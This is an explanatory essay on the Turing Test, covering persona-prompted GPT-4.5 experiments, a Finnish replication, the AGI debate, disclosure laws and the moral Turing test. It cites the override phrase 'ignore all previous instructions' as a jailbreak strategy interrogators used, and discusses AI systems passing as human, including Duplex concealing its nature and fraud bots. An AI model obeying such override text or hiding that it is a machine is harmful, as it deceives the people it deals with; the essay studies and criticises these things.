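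Jones and Bergen ran the five-minute version twice, first with 126 psychology undergraduates at their university and then with 158 people from Prolific. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as witness. The interrogator chatted with a person and a machine in separate windows on a split screen, and could send each of them one message at a time. After five minutes, or sooner, the interrogator had to say which was the human, how sure they were and why. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages over 4.2 minutes, so an interrogator typically had time for about four questions to each witness.

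Jones and Bergen mainly tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, each with two prompts. In the shorter prompt, they told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. They also gave it the rules, recent news and some facts that the human players would know. The longer one, the persona prompt, added the character of a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. They had chosen this prompt and these two models after trying five prompts and seven models. The baselines were ELIZA and GPT-4o without a persona.

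The win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human.

| Machine witness | Undergraduates, 5 min | Prolific, 5 min | Both groups | Prolific, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% | – |
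| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% | – |

To check whether five minutes was too short, Jones and Bergen ran 15-minute games with 205 new people from Prolific, who played 396 games and could not finish early. The median conversation now had 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 replaced it. LLaMa passed again, and GPT-5 passed too. Win rates for LLaMa and ELIZA were each about ten percentage points lower than in the five-minute games on Prolific. The extra time may have helped interrogators a little, but drops of this size could also be due to chance.

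### What counts as a pass

Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if its win rate is not significantly below 50 per cent, meaning that chance could easily explain any shortfall. That threshold is natural for a three-party game because two human witnesses competing against each other would average 50 per cent.

The rule's weakness is that a machine can pass simply because there is too little evidence against it. It would pass if bored interrogators picked at random, and it might pass if the experiment had too few games to reveal a difference. The experiment included ELIZA to guard against both problems. Interrogators in each group picked the human over ELIZA far more often than chance would predict, so most of them were paying attention and the experiment could detect a weak machine.

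This safeguard is only partial. GPT-4.5 without a persona won 42 per cent of its 76 games in the Prolific group, which is within the range of chance, so it technically passed. Among the undergraduates it won 28 per cent and clearly failed. LLaMa with the persona won 45 per cent of its 108 games among the undergraduates, but this is also weak evidence of passing, because a machine with a true win rate of 40 per cent could easily have done the same. The result for GPT-4.5 with the persona is firmer, since it won significantly more than half its games in both groups.

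Reversing every verdict in GPT-4.5's games would have identified the machine 73 per cent of the time, so it was hardly indistinguishable from the human witnesses. Jones and Bergen reply that people also differ in how human they seem to strangers, and that some would regularly beat others at this game. They argue that interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines write, and that a machine can fit their idea of a person better than a real person does. They add that the human witnesses might have matched GPT-4.5 if they had also been told to play a slangy 19-year-old.

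### What the interrogators asked

Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of the five-minute games, asking about the witness's day or job. They asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half of the games. Only 12 per cent of games included questions on knowledge or reasoning, the kind Turing used in his sample dialogue.

Interrogators did best with two strategies that few of them used: saying something bizarre, such as a burst of random letters, or trying a jailbreak, a message meant to make a model abandon its instructions ("ignore all previous instructions"). Jones and Bergen warn that the people who tried these may have been better at the game anyway. Questions about the weather or human experiences helped least. Models are trained on a great deal of writing about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face, so they can describe such things easily. In the two-party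 study of 2024, however, questions about human experiences were among the more successful, with 75 per cent of verdicts correct in games that included them. That study used different models and a different format, but the contrast suggests that questions which expose one model may not work on another.

When interrogators explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned style (27 per cent), such as a typo, or the flow of the conversation (23 per cent). Many cited only a feeling. Their verdicts were most accurate when they considered how directly a witness dealt with questions, or when they judged a witness human for not knowing something. To pass as human, a model has to answer as if it lacked much of its knowledge, like the machine that gets a sum wrong in Turing's example.

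Knowing about language models seemed to help interrogators on the public website in 2023, but it made no consistent difference in the later experiments. The undergraduates did better than the Prolific workers with nearly every kind of question, possibly because they shared a campus with the human witnesses and could ask about current slang or where to eat lunch. They still picked GPT-4.5 with its persona as the human, over a fellow student, in more than two-thirds of games.

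### Manner and ability

ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, won 23 per cent of its games, and GPT-4o won 21 per cent. GPT-4o is by far the more capable program, so the win rate does not measure intelligence. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be the human because it was unlike what they expected of an AI. One found it sarcastic, and another doubted that an AI would be so rude.

GPT-4o also had no persona, so a fair test of whether manner drives the score has to include the stronger models, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa, in the same condition. They did somewhat better, at 36 and 38 per cent respectively, but not by a reliable margin. Without a persona, GPT-4.5 was not significantly ahead of ELIZA in either group, and LLaMa was ahead only on Prolific. Adding the persona raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36 to 73 per cent. The extra instructions did not change the model's intelligence, so most of that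 increase has to come from manner.

A model's score depends on its ability as well as its instructions. With the same persona, GPT-4.5 won 73 per cent of its games and LLaMa won 56 per cent. ELIZA could not have used the instructions at all, because turning a short description into a character who can answer whatever a stranger types takes considerable skill with language. A low score might therefore mean that a model lacks ability, or only that it writes like an assistant.

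Jones and Bergen argue that the prompt does not spoil the result, because every machine needs instructions of some kind and a model with none would lose at once by admitting what it was. They add that developers could train the persona into a model instead of using a prompt. This is a good defence of calling the result a pass, but it gives less support to the idea that the pass measures intelligence. Jones and Bergen do not claim much for that idea, since they think the test measures humanlikeness, for which intelligence is no longer enough. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models can appear human but may be worse at working out what appearing human requires.

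They also argue that tricks of style cannot explain a win in the three-party test, because the machine has to seem more human than a real person in the same test. This argument is less convincing, because if interrogators judge mainly by style, a machine with the right style can beat a person who happens to write carefully. This happened in a later experiment in Finland.

### A Finnish test with a prompt the model wrote

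In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) tested ChatGPT 5.2 in a three-party Turing test, held in Finnish in May 2026. They preregistered a prediction that the model would fail. Finnish makes up little of the text that models learn from, and spoken Finnish differs markedly from written Finnish. In earlier imitation games between people, even Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland had struggled to pass as majority Finns.

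The researchers also addressed the complaint that experimenters coach the machine. They told the model about the experiment and asked it to suggest a prompt that would make a language model a credible imitator. It produced a persona much like the one Jones and Bergen had used: a Finnish student or worker aged 18 to 35 who types quickly on a phone, leaves sentences unfinished, forgets details and tries to seem ordinary instead of clever. So a newer model could work out how to appear human, at least when asked to plan beforehand. If Turing meant to distinguish tricks that a machine learns for itself from tricks that its makers plant, this is closer to the first kind. The researchers added one instruction, to match the length of each reply to the human's, and acknowledge that it may have helped the model.

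Thirty-six people finished the game, which had no time limit and took 30 to 100 minutes. At the end, 17 picked the human, 16 picked the machine and three were undecided. That is too few games to prove much, especially without ELIZA as a check, and judges who are right two times in three could have produced the same result. The verdicts judges gave after each question are better evidence because there were 178 of them, of which 66 were right, 70 were wrong and 42 were undecided.

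Judges who relied on language did worse than chance. In 23 cases they cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, and they were right twice and wrong 15 times. One judge asked what advice the players would give their ten-year-old selves. The machine said not to worry so much about what other people think, in casual spelling and with a comma missing. The human recommended taking up exercise earlier and buying Bitcoin at 18. The judge mistook the machine for the human because of the missing comma and the slang. Judges who looked for signs of a personal life, or tested the known limits of language models, were right more often than wrong.

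Segersven and Henttonen conclude that the result depends partly on what judges believe machines can do, and that the test measures whether a machine can pass as a member of a particular community. In an earlier test among rock climbers, a model used the slang and got the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) put 17 people and 19 language models into group discussions in which each participant judged the others and was judged by them. People still mistook some of the models for humans.

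### The argument in *Nature*

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) used the 73 per cent result to support a much larger claim in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in *Nature* in February. (Leon Bergen, one of its four authors, is not the Benjamin Bergen of the experiments.) In the passage that Briefly reprints under the same title, they say the answer to Turing's question now "looks like 'yes'". They mention GPT-4.5's win rate first, then gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad and help with proving theorems.

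Chen and his co-authors treat the Turing Test as the weakest part of their evidence. According to Johnson's summary for the University of California, they sort evidence into three tiers. The lowest, the Turing-test level, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert level includes olympiad medals and PhD-level problems in several fields, and the superhuman level requires revolutionary discoveries. They hold that the best models have reached the first two, and that few humans reach the third. We judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and Chen and his co-authors think we should judge machines the same way.

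Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, answered this in the comments under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. He began with the giant look-up table that Block made famous, but his better point concerns evidence. In a grocery shop, you can tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree. If you learnt that many people had been making objects that look like fruit, a glance would no longer be enough. Similarly, good answers from a person are evidence of intelligence partly because we know they came from a human brain. We know that a language model's answers did not, and taking that into account is not prejudice against machines.

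This shows that the same transcript can be weaker evidence about a machine than about a person, but not that the machine is unintelligent. Maudlin goes further and says that language models prove an unintelligent system can give good answers without being bigger than the universe, as a look-up table would have to be. Language models prove this only if they are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

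Other critics attacked the comment's definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can. Daniel Story, in the same discussion, found it puzzling that the comment made humans the standard but later dismissed the demand for a body as human-centred bias. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects more to the question than to the answer, and complains that the comment slips from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if they were the same. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published a reply with Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus says that claims that AGI has arrived confuse high scores on benchmarks, which developers can often game, with flexibility in the real world.

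The 73 per cent result adds little to the case in *Nature*. It showed that GPT-4.5 could hold a short, casual conversation in character once someone told it what part to play. Defenders of the case could fairly say that an ability still counts if it appears only on request, but the claim to human-level intelligence has to rest on the second tier, which has nothing to do with passing as human.

### Credulous and incredulous judges

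Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, thinks we should ask whether a system has consistently passed many Turing-like tests with many judges, rather than whether it has passed "the" Turing Test, because there are only various tests that resemble Turing's. His answer depends on the judge. Language models have clearly passed with credulous judges, who have a friendly conversation and compare the machine with ordinary people. They generally have not convinced incredulous judges, who are experts that probe aggressively and compare the machine with an ideally intelligent human, that they are intelligent.

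Rapaport compares the test to a cooking competition, in which a judge who hates blue cheese may mark down a dish that everybody else loves. Someone once talked to ELIZA while pretending to be Hamlet, and the program happened to repeat an earlier remark at a point where it suggested a new interpretation of the play. The user was impressed, but Rapaport thinks this shows more about the user than about ELIZA.

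Jones and Bergen's interrogators fit neither description. They were not experts, but they knew that one of the two witnesses was a machine and were trying to catch it, so they were less trusting than Rapaport's credulous judge. His incredulous judge compares the machine with an ideally intelligent human. That standard is far from Turing's, since most people would fail it.

Rapaport doubts that asking a machine for its reasons, as in Turing's viva voce, can show that it understands. In 2023 the computer scientist Lance Fortnow asked ChatGPT why it had used female pronouns in a translation. It replied that the person in the text, Vera T. Sós, had a woman's name. This is the right reason, but Rapaport asked Fortnow how he knew that it was the model's reason and not just more plausible text. Fortnow conceded that there was some circularity. People also make up reasons for what they have done,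 but the problem still makes a good answer to "why?" weaker evidence of understanding than Turing took it to be.

Jones and Bergen suggest harder versions of the test, with games lasting an hour or more, interrogators who are experts in AI or psychology, rewards for correct verdicts, and practice with feedback. Using AI experts would break Turing's 1952 rule. An expert's success could also mean different things. She might catch the machine by asking something it plainly fails to understand, which would count against its intelligence. Or she might type "ignore all previous instructions" and see it drop its character, which would reveal a quirk of its training. Both would lower its win rate by the same amount, so researchers would have to read the transcripts to tell which had happened.

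## Does the test matter to people who use automated assistants?

Whether an automated assistant could pass the Turing Test makes little difference to most people who use one. They opened the app themselves, so they know they are typing to a machine. The test matters more to people who deal with a machine without knowing it, such as a receptionist who answers a call from one trying to book an appointment.

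In a game of the kind Jones and Bergen ran, the interrogator only has to work out which player is human. A woman who asks an assistant to turn rough notes into a letter already knows she is using a machine. She is pleased if the letter arrives in three seconds without a spelling mistake, although a reply like that would give the machine away in the game. She has to decide whether the letter is right, and whether she can send the next one without checking it.

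Developers therefore train assistants to behave in ways that make them fail the Turing test. An assistant answers fast, knows far more than any one person and normally admits to being a machine if asked. This helps explain why GPT-4.5 usually failed until Jones and Bergen gave it a character to play.

### A question about two medicines

Suppose a man who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, has a sore back and asks whether he can take ibuprofen. The safe answer is no, unless his doctor agrees, because taking both raises his risk of serious bleeding.

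One program answers within a second. It gives the warning, explains that ibuprofen irritates the stomach lining and makes platelets less effective, names other painkillers with the same risk, and lists the signs of bleeding that need urgent help. This answer serves the man well, but the program would fail the test. An interrogator would spot it immediately, since hardly anybody knows all that or types that fast. Another program waits a few seconds and writes that the combination should be fine, because its dad takes both. Many interrogators would take this program for a person, because people do say such things, but its advice could put the man in hospital.

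A better interrogator would not solve this problem. A pharmacist would see that the second answer was dangerous, but the game would still require her to judge whether a human might have given it, and many humans would.

The man also needs more than one correct answer. He needs to know how often the program is right about questions like his, whether it asks what else he takes, and whether it tells him when its answer is uncertain. Researchers could measure this by giving the program several hundred such questions and having pharmacists mark the replies. They might also want to compare the program with people, since his alternative may be to ask a neighbour, but they would compare how often each was right, not how human each sounded.

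### Imitation as a goal for engineers

The complaint that the test rewards the wrong things is much older than today's assistants. In 1995 the AI researchers Hayes and Ford, in *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, urged their field to move the test "from the textbooks to the history books".

Part of their case is that a machine has to do more than talk like a person to win the game. It also has to keep track of the impression it is making, hide any talent that humans lack and make its human rival look mechanical. One winner of the Loebner Prize sometimes mistyped a word on purpose, then backspaced to correct it at human typing speed. They wrote that engineers who pursue this goal will make "an artificial con artist". They also complained that the game cannot measure partial progress, because a few mistakes can expose a player who is convincing the rest of the time. The win rates that experimenters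 now report do not solve this, because they do not rank programs by ability.

Hayes and Ford argue mainly that a program exactly like a human being would add very little, because there are already plenty of people and we value computer programs largely for doing what people can't. They wanted machines that strengthen human thinking as hydraulic power strengthens human muscles. Disguising such a machine as a person so that it could win the imitation game would not make it any better at that job.

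They meant the comparison seriously. For centuries inventors tried to fly by copying birds, and a 1911 textbook on aeroplane design still included the idea of a flapping wing. The Wright brothers made progress by splitting the problem into parts, such as lift, lateral stability and power-to-weight ratio, and solving each by whatever means worked. Aeroplanes can now fly at three times the speed of sound, but none can land on a branch, and all would fail a test of resemblance to birds.

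Large language models don't fit this history neatly, because their makers got useful programs by training them to continue human writing, which is a kind of imitation. Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, counts it as a scientific discovery that a machine can master language from patterns of use, without hand-written rules. So imitation turned out to be a better method than the story of flight suggests. It is still a poor goal for an assistant, and the same makers went on to train their models to give answers no ordinary person could.

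Gonçalves also objects that Hayes and Ford looked for a practical experiment in a paper that offered a thought experiment. That may clear Turing of their criticism, but their argument about what engineers should build doesn't depend on what he intended. Robert French argued in 1990 that only something with human experience could pass the test. In *Moving Beyond the Turing Test* (2012), he took a view similar to Hayes and Ford's, that computers should interact with people and not imitate them.

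### The Turing Trap

Brynjolfsson (2022), an economist at Stanford, makes an economic case against the same goal in *The Turing Trap*. He distinguishes automation, in which machines do work that people already do, from augmentation, in which machines let people do something new. Augmentation keeps workers indispensable, so they can insist on a share of what they help to produce. Automation makes workers easier to replace, so they lose bargaining power, first over wages and then in politics, because concentrated wealth tends to bring concentrated influence. A government could still redistribute the gains, but recipients would depend on the goodwill of whoever controlled the machines. The trap is a stable state in which people without power cannot improve their position.

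He also argues that automating existing work creates less value than making new things possible. Suppose the mythical inventor Daedalus had built machines that did all the work of ancient Greece, including herding sheep, making pots, weaving tunics and bleeding the sick. The Greeks would have had endless leisure but no better medicine. Most of the value that economies have created since then came from goods and services the ancient Greeks didn't have. More recently, Jeff Bezos could have saved a little money by putting robot cashiers in bookshops, but Amazon instead changed how people find, assess and buy books.

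Brynjolfsson blames incentives for the pull towards automation. Researchers like to copy human abilities because they know in advance that the task is possible. Managers find it simple to replace a worker with a machine in one task and measure the saving. The American tax code also favours capital over labour. In 2021 the top federal rate was 37 per cent on income from work and 20 per cent on long-term capital gains. Brynjolfsson proposes correcting these incentives rather than slowing the technology down.

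The bookshop example is weak. Gonçalves asks whether Amazon's subcontracted workers have any bargaining power, and whether its warehouse machines augment the workers or the reverse. Brynjolfsson concedes in a note that economists find the distinction between augmentation and automation clearer in theory than in practice. For example, a tool that lets one lawyer do the work of three augments her but may well automate the jobs of the other two.

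Brynjolfsson's argument is also less closely connected to the Turing Test than its name suggests. A ticket machine can replace a clerk without passing for human. Passing for human helps an employer replace staff only where customers want to deal with a person and can't see who is answering. The argument is better as a warning about copying human abilities than as a criticism of the test, which also rewards machines for hiding abilities that an employer would want.

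### The Royal Society meeting

In October 2025 the Royal Society in London hosted a one-day meeting for the 75th anniversary of Turing's paper. According to Communications of the ACM, participants generally agreed that it was time to retire the test. Wendy Hall, the computer scientist who opened the meeting, said that Turing had overestimated human intelligence, because people are so easy to fool. Alan Kay, a pioneer of personal computing, suggested that papers should have a half-life.

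Turing may have known more about this weakness than Hall acknowledged. Gonçalves quotes Turing's 1948 remark that playing chess against a machine gives "a definite feeling that one is pitting one's wits against something alive".

Several speakers wanted to change what researchers test for. *75 Years of the Turing Test*, by malm, who attended the event, reports that the computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt asked whether we now need tests of robustness, truth and reasoning as well as fluency. The philosopher Shannon Vallor said we should stop asking whether a machine is intelligent and ask exactly what it does. A *Nature* report, excerpted in Briefly's *AI language models killed the Turing test*, quotes the advice to work out what kind of AI we want "and test for those things instead".

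In August 2026 seven researchers proposed a way to organise such tests in the journal *Science*. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a summary from a Cambridge research centre, gives their three headings:

- Diversity means whether a system's strengths and weaknesses suit the role it has.
- Partnership means whether working with it strengthens people's own abilities or leaves them dependent.
- Systemicity means whether its use benefits society overall.

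In the case of the two medicines, diversity would cover whether the program knows about drug interactions, partnership would cover whether the man stops reading the leaflet in the box, and systemicity would cover what happens when millions of patients stop phoning a pharmacist. These are better questions for a user than who typed the answer, but only the first could be answered by a quick experiment. The others would take years of observation.

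Much of the worry at the Royal Society meeting was about people trusting chatbots too much, which is a separate problem from mistaking them for humans. One example was law firms that drafted legal briefs with models prone to inventing things. A lawyer who does this knows she is using a machine but overestimates its reliability. No Turing Test could reveal that mistake, because the test measures only whether people can tell a machine from a human.

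### When somebody hides the machine

The test becomes relevant again when people don't know whether they are talking to a person or a machine. In UC San Diego's article on the three-party experiments, Jones advises people to be much less confident that strangers online are human. Bergen adds that plenty of people would like to use bots to persuade others to reveal their social security numbers, vote for a party or buy a product.

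In cases like these, the person needs to know whether they are talking to a human or a program. Someone who has written to a new friend for months would learn something important if they discovered that the friend was a program, even if every message had been kind and accurate. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called such programs "counterfeit people" in a 2023 essay for *The Atlantic*. He thought they would damage trust throughout society, as counterfeit money does, and he wanted the law to punish those who make them or pass them on.

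The persona prompt weakened the case for treating a pass as a sign of intelligence, but it doesn't weaken the warning about fraud, because a fraudster would readily write such a prompt.

An ordinary assistant can also raise the problem if it deals with other people on its user's behalf. In May 2018 Google played recordings of Duplex, a system that made phone calls for its users. In one, Duplex rang a hair salon to book an appointment, saying "um" and "mm-hmm", and the woman who answered gave no sign of realising that she was talking to a machine. The customer knew what was making the call, but the woman didn't, and the hesitations made it harder for her to find out. Critics objected even though the call had produced a good booking, because Google had decided for her that she did not need to know. Google then promised that Duplex would identify itself.

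People respond socially even to things they know are machines, so telling them the truth does not remove every illusion. In *Deceitful Media* (2021), the media scholar Simone Natale calls this "banal deception", meaning everyday illusions, such as a voice assistant's name and friendly manner, that users go along with because they find them useful or pleasant. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room while she talked to ELIZA, even though she had watched him work on the program for months. The New World's *Was the Turing Test always meaningless?* (2025) compares the effect to that of a marionette, whose gestures move an audience that knows the puppet is made of wood.

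The Turing Test cannot detect banal deception because it records only what the interrogator believes about a player's identity, and in such cases that belief is correct. The deception may still matter, since the man with the sore back could know he was asking a machine and take its bad advice anyway because it sounded confident and seemed to care about him.

### Disclosure laws

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI by the time the interaction starts. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), a company that breaks the Act's transparency rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

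A set of amendments called the AI Omnibus came into force a week earlier, on 27 July. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 or later, but, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains, it left the substance of the transparency duties alone. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes that providers with a system on the market before 2 August have until 2 December 2026 to meet one of these duties, which is to put machine-readable marks on the text, images, audio and video the system generates. The duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine has no grace period.

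It makes an exception where this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. The European Commission (2026) issued guidelines in July that limit the exception to cases with "almost no doubt left". A coding assistant available only to professional developers qualifies, and so does a computer-controlled character in a single-player video game. A helpdesk chatbot does not qualify if its users might think a person is writing. The guidelines are not binding, but Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the Commission means them to shape how national authorities enforce the rules.

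This standard resembles the Turing Test, but Turing's interrogator knows that there is a machine and tries to identify it, while the European Commission has in mind someone who isn't looking for one. The Commission points out that people who know that chatbots exist do not necessarily recognise one. A program that a suspicious interrogator would always identify could therefore still need a label. The guidelines exempt systems that researchers build solely to study whether people can tell AI from humans in conversation. Without that exemption, an experimenter in Europe might have to tell the interrogator which player was the machine.

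Phone calls like Duplex's now fall under the guidelines. An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for someone, must disclose to the people it deals with that it is artificial and whom it is acting for. For phone calls, the European Commission suggests a spoken statement at the start and does not accept a tone alone. A system must also disclose what it is whenever someone asks, so a judge in an imitation game could identify the machine by asking.

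The guidelines also partly address banal deception. One clear notice is usually enough, but the European Commission expects reminders where people may become attached to a companion program, or where the risk of misleading them is greater, as with health advice. These notices are meant to help people decide how far to trust what they read, but the man asking about ibuprofen may see several and still not know whether the answer is right. People also tend to rate answers lower when they believe a machine wrote them, so a notice could put him off good advice as easily as bad.

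California has a much narrower law, which Perkins Coie's *I Am Robot* dates to 1 July 2019. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* makes it unlawful to use a bot online to mislead a person in the state about its artificial identity, but only if the aim is to deceive that person about the content of the communication in order to promote a sale or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. Of Bergen's three examples, the section covers votes and sales but not social security numbers, which prosecutors would have to pursue under other laws. It would not obviously cover a call like Duplex's either, because the bot used the telephone and had nothing to sell. The State Assembly voted 77 to 2 in June 2025 to pass a bill amending the law, but LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025) records that the bill stalled in committee that August.

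Disclosure laws work best on companies that have a reputation and money to lose. A fraudster won't disclose the machine, so the target has to spot it unaided. Jones and Bergen's interrogators usually failed to spot GPT-4.5 when it adopted a persona, even though they knew to look for a machine.

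## What is a moral Turing test, and what is the case for one?

A moral Turing test (MTT) is a Turing Test in which the interrogator may ask only about morality. The machine passes if interrogators can tell it from a human no more often than they would by guessing. The philosophers Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed it in 2000, in *Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent*. They immediately saw faults in this test and described another version to address them. In the comparative moral Turing test (cMTT), the judge says which of two agents is less moral, and the machine passes if judges do not pick it more often than the human.

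*The Turing Triage Test* (Sparrow, 2004) proposes a similarly named test of whether a machine has moral standing, meaning a claim to be treated well, rather than whether it treats others well. In this test, a hospital doctor has only enough electricity to keep either the machine running or a patient alive. The machine passes if the doctor finds this choice as hard as a choice between two patients.

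### Building before the ethicists agree

An artificial moral agent is a machine that makes morally significant choices for itself. Suppose a team is building one to look after old people at home, and must decide what it should do when a man refuses to take his heart tablets. A follower of John Stuart Mill, who judged acts by how much happiness they produce, would have the robot estimate what will happen if it nags him, phones his daughter or leaves him alone. A follower of Immanuel Kant would have it act only on a rule that everyone could follow, and respect the man's refusal as the decision of a rational person.

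Kant and Mill might want the robot to do different things, and they would also judge its design differently. In a passage that Stahl quotes in *Information, Ethics, and Computers* (2004), Allen and his co-authors wrote that on Kant's view a designer would have to build in "certain specific cognitive processes". Mill's view allows any mechanism that gets good results.

Choosing one theory would not solve the problem either. A machine that maximises everyone's benefit would need to know the future, as Stahl points out, and any date at which it stops counting consequences is arbitrary. Allen himself warned in 2002 that such a calculation could become a "computational black hole". A Kantian machine could also fail to reach a decision, because two rules might both pass Kant's test and still conflict.

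Philosophers have argued about these theories for centuries, and the team cannot wait for them to agree. Allen and his co-authors therefore followed Turing in replacing a disputed question with a game, hoping to "bypass disagreements about ethical standards". The interrogator in the MTT has to say which of the two players is the machine, a factual question whose answer the experimenter knows. A Kantian and a follower of Mill can both play without resolving their disagreements about ethics.

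### Saying and doing

A machine does well on the moral Turing test (MTT) by stating good reasons. Allen and his co-authors saw that philosophers would disagree about how much this matters. Kant required a good agent to reason in the right way as well as do the right thing, so a Kantian might accept a test of reasons. Mill thought that an act could be good whatever its motive, so his followers would say that the test puts too much weight on explanation. Many people also regard young children, and even dogs, as moral agents, although neither can explain their actions.

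A Kantian has less reason to favor the test than this suggests. Kant cared about the reason that moved the agent, but the interrogator learns only the reason the agent gives. A swindler can explain very well why robbing pensioners is wrong without being moved by that reason.

Allen and his co-authors also suggested testing conduct instead of talk. The interrogator would read descriptions of what a human and a machine had actually done in morally significant situations, with all identifying details removed, and would again say which was the machine.

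Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, object that even this version does not test action. They distinguish attributing morality, which means calling an act right or wrong, from performing a moral act. Someone who never helps anybody can still correctly say that it was good of Mr X to help Mr Y. This is a fair criticism of the conversational test, but it applies poorly to the revised one, because Thomas and Hussain write as if the machine were judging the acts described, whereas Allen and his co-authors meant acts that the machine had carried out itself.

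Another difficulty is that somebody has to write the descriptions. Stahl gives the example of pushing an old lady off the pavement into the road. The person who pushed her might have been saving her from a mad skater, doing what she asked, or trying to kill her. If the description leaves out the skater, a rescue looks like an assault. The writer must therefore decide before the test which facts matter morally, which is a large part of what the test was supposed to examine.

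### A machine that fails by being kind

Both versions of the MTT still penalise a machine for differing from a human in any way, even for the better. Just as Turing's machine had to get its sums wrong to pass as a person, a machine in an MTT might have to be a little selfish or tell the occasional lie.

Suppose 100 judges each read a machine's answers and a human's answers to the same moral questions. 75 judges correctly identify the machine, and they say they recognised it because its answers were kinder. The machine clearly fails the MTT, because if all the judges had been guessing, about 50 would have been right, and the chance of 75 or more being right is less than one in a million.

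The experimenter then asks the same judges which of the two is less moral. The 75 who thought the machine kinder all pick the human. Even if the other 25 all pick the machine, that is half the number expected by chance, so the machine easily passes the cMTT with the same answers that failed the MTT. A machine that 75 judges recognised by its cruelty would fail both tests, so only the cMTT distinguishes the kind machine from the cruel one.

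### Is "no worse than a human" good enough?

Allen and his co-authors worried that the cMTT sets too low a standard. People lie, lose their tempers and favour their friends, and we might not accept such behaviour from a machine merely because a person would have done the same. They also suspected that no computer could achieve moral perfection by calculation. An acceptable standard presumably lies in between, but the cMTT doesn't specify it.

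The result also depends on which human the machine is compared with. The same machine might easily be judged more moral than a con man but less moral than a hospice nurse. Adding up the verdicts can also hide a disaster. If a machine behaves slightly better than the human in 49 of 50 situations but lets a child drown in the other, judges who compare the two case by case will pick the machine as less moral only once. The experimenter could give the drowning more weight, but then someone has to decide how many small kindnesses a death outweighs, and ethicists disagree about such questions.

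Gerdes and Øhrstrøm (2015), in *Issues in robot ethics*, agree that human performance is too low a target. They want robots to be more reliable and less easily distracted than people when reasoning about what to do. They therefore describe the cMTT as a way to determine which agent is "unfailingly more moral". This standard is much stricter than that of the original test, in which the machine only has to avoid seeming less moral than the human.

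A deeper problem with the cMTT is that it gives up the MTT's main attraction. The judge has to decide which one is less moral instead of which one is the machine, and only the second question has an answer that does not depend on anyone's ethics. In the case of the man and his tablets, a judge who follows Mill might mark down a robot that left the man alone, and a Kantian might mark down one that went behind his back to his daughter. The experimenter would then be measuring the judges' moral views along with the machine's conduct.

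This need not be fatal, because people can often agree about particular cases without agreeing on a theory. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy made this point in an exchange with Allen in *The Future of Moral Machines*, a 2011 online forum. Dancy wrote that there are no general criteria for negligence, yet people who understand the idea can recognise it case by case, which is why the law leaves the matter to juries. In his view, we want a machine to respond as a wise or virtuous person would, whether or not it follows any principles. Allen largely agreed. He thought ethical theories might be mainly useful for suggesting ways to evaluate an act afterwards, such as by its effect on welfare or its respect for others, even if the agent had not reasoned from them at the time.

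A panel of judges in a cMTT is rather like such a jury. When the judges agree, the designers learn something useful without needing a theory. But the score hides any disagreement, and in those cases the designers would learn more from the judges' reasons.

Wendell Wallach and Allen returned to the idea in their book *Moral Machines* (2009). They knew the test's faults but thought that some form of it might be the only workable measure available. They discussed it again in a 2012 conference paper, alongside Searle's Chinese Room. Their modest case for the test is that a poor measure can be worth using if the alternative is to release machines with no check on their conduct, although passing would not prove that a machine is safe.

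### Judging other people

The best general argument for a behavioural test of morality is that we already judge one another by behaviour, since nobody can look inside another person's conscience. We call a woman generous, for example, because of what she gives and how she gives it. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm ask why we should demand something more, or something different, from robots. This argument extends Turing's reply to Jefferson from thinking to morality.

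Many moral philosophers would answer that behaviour is only a sign of what matters. Aristotle distinguished being good from merely acting well. Kant described a shopkeeper who gives every customer the right change because honesty is good for business. The shopkeeper acts correctly, but Kant gave him no moral credit.

Even someone who cares only about results has a reason to ask why the shopkeeper is honest. If he is honest to protect his reputation, he may cheat a tourist who will never come back. Knowing his motive helps predict what he will do in new situations, and the same applies to a robot that is about to move from laboratory tests into people's homes.

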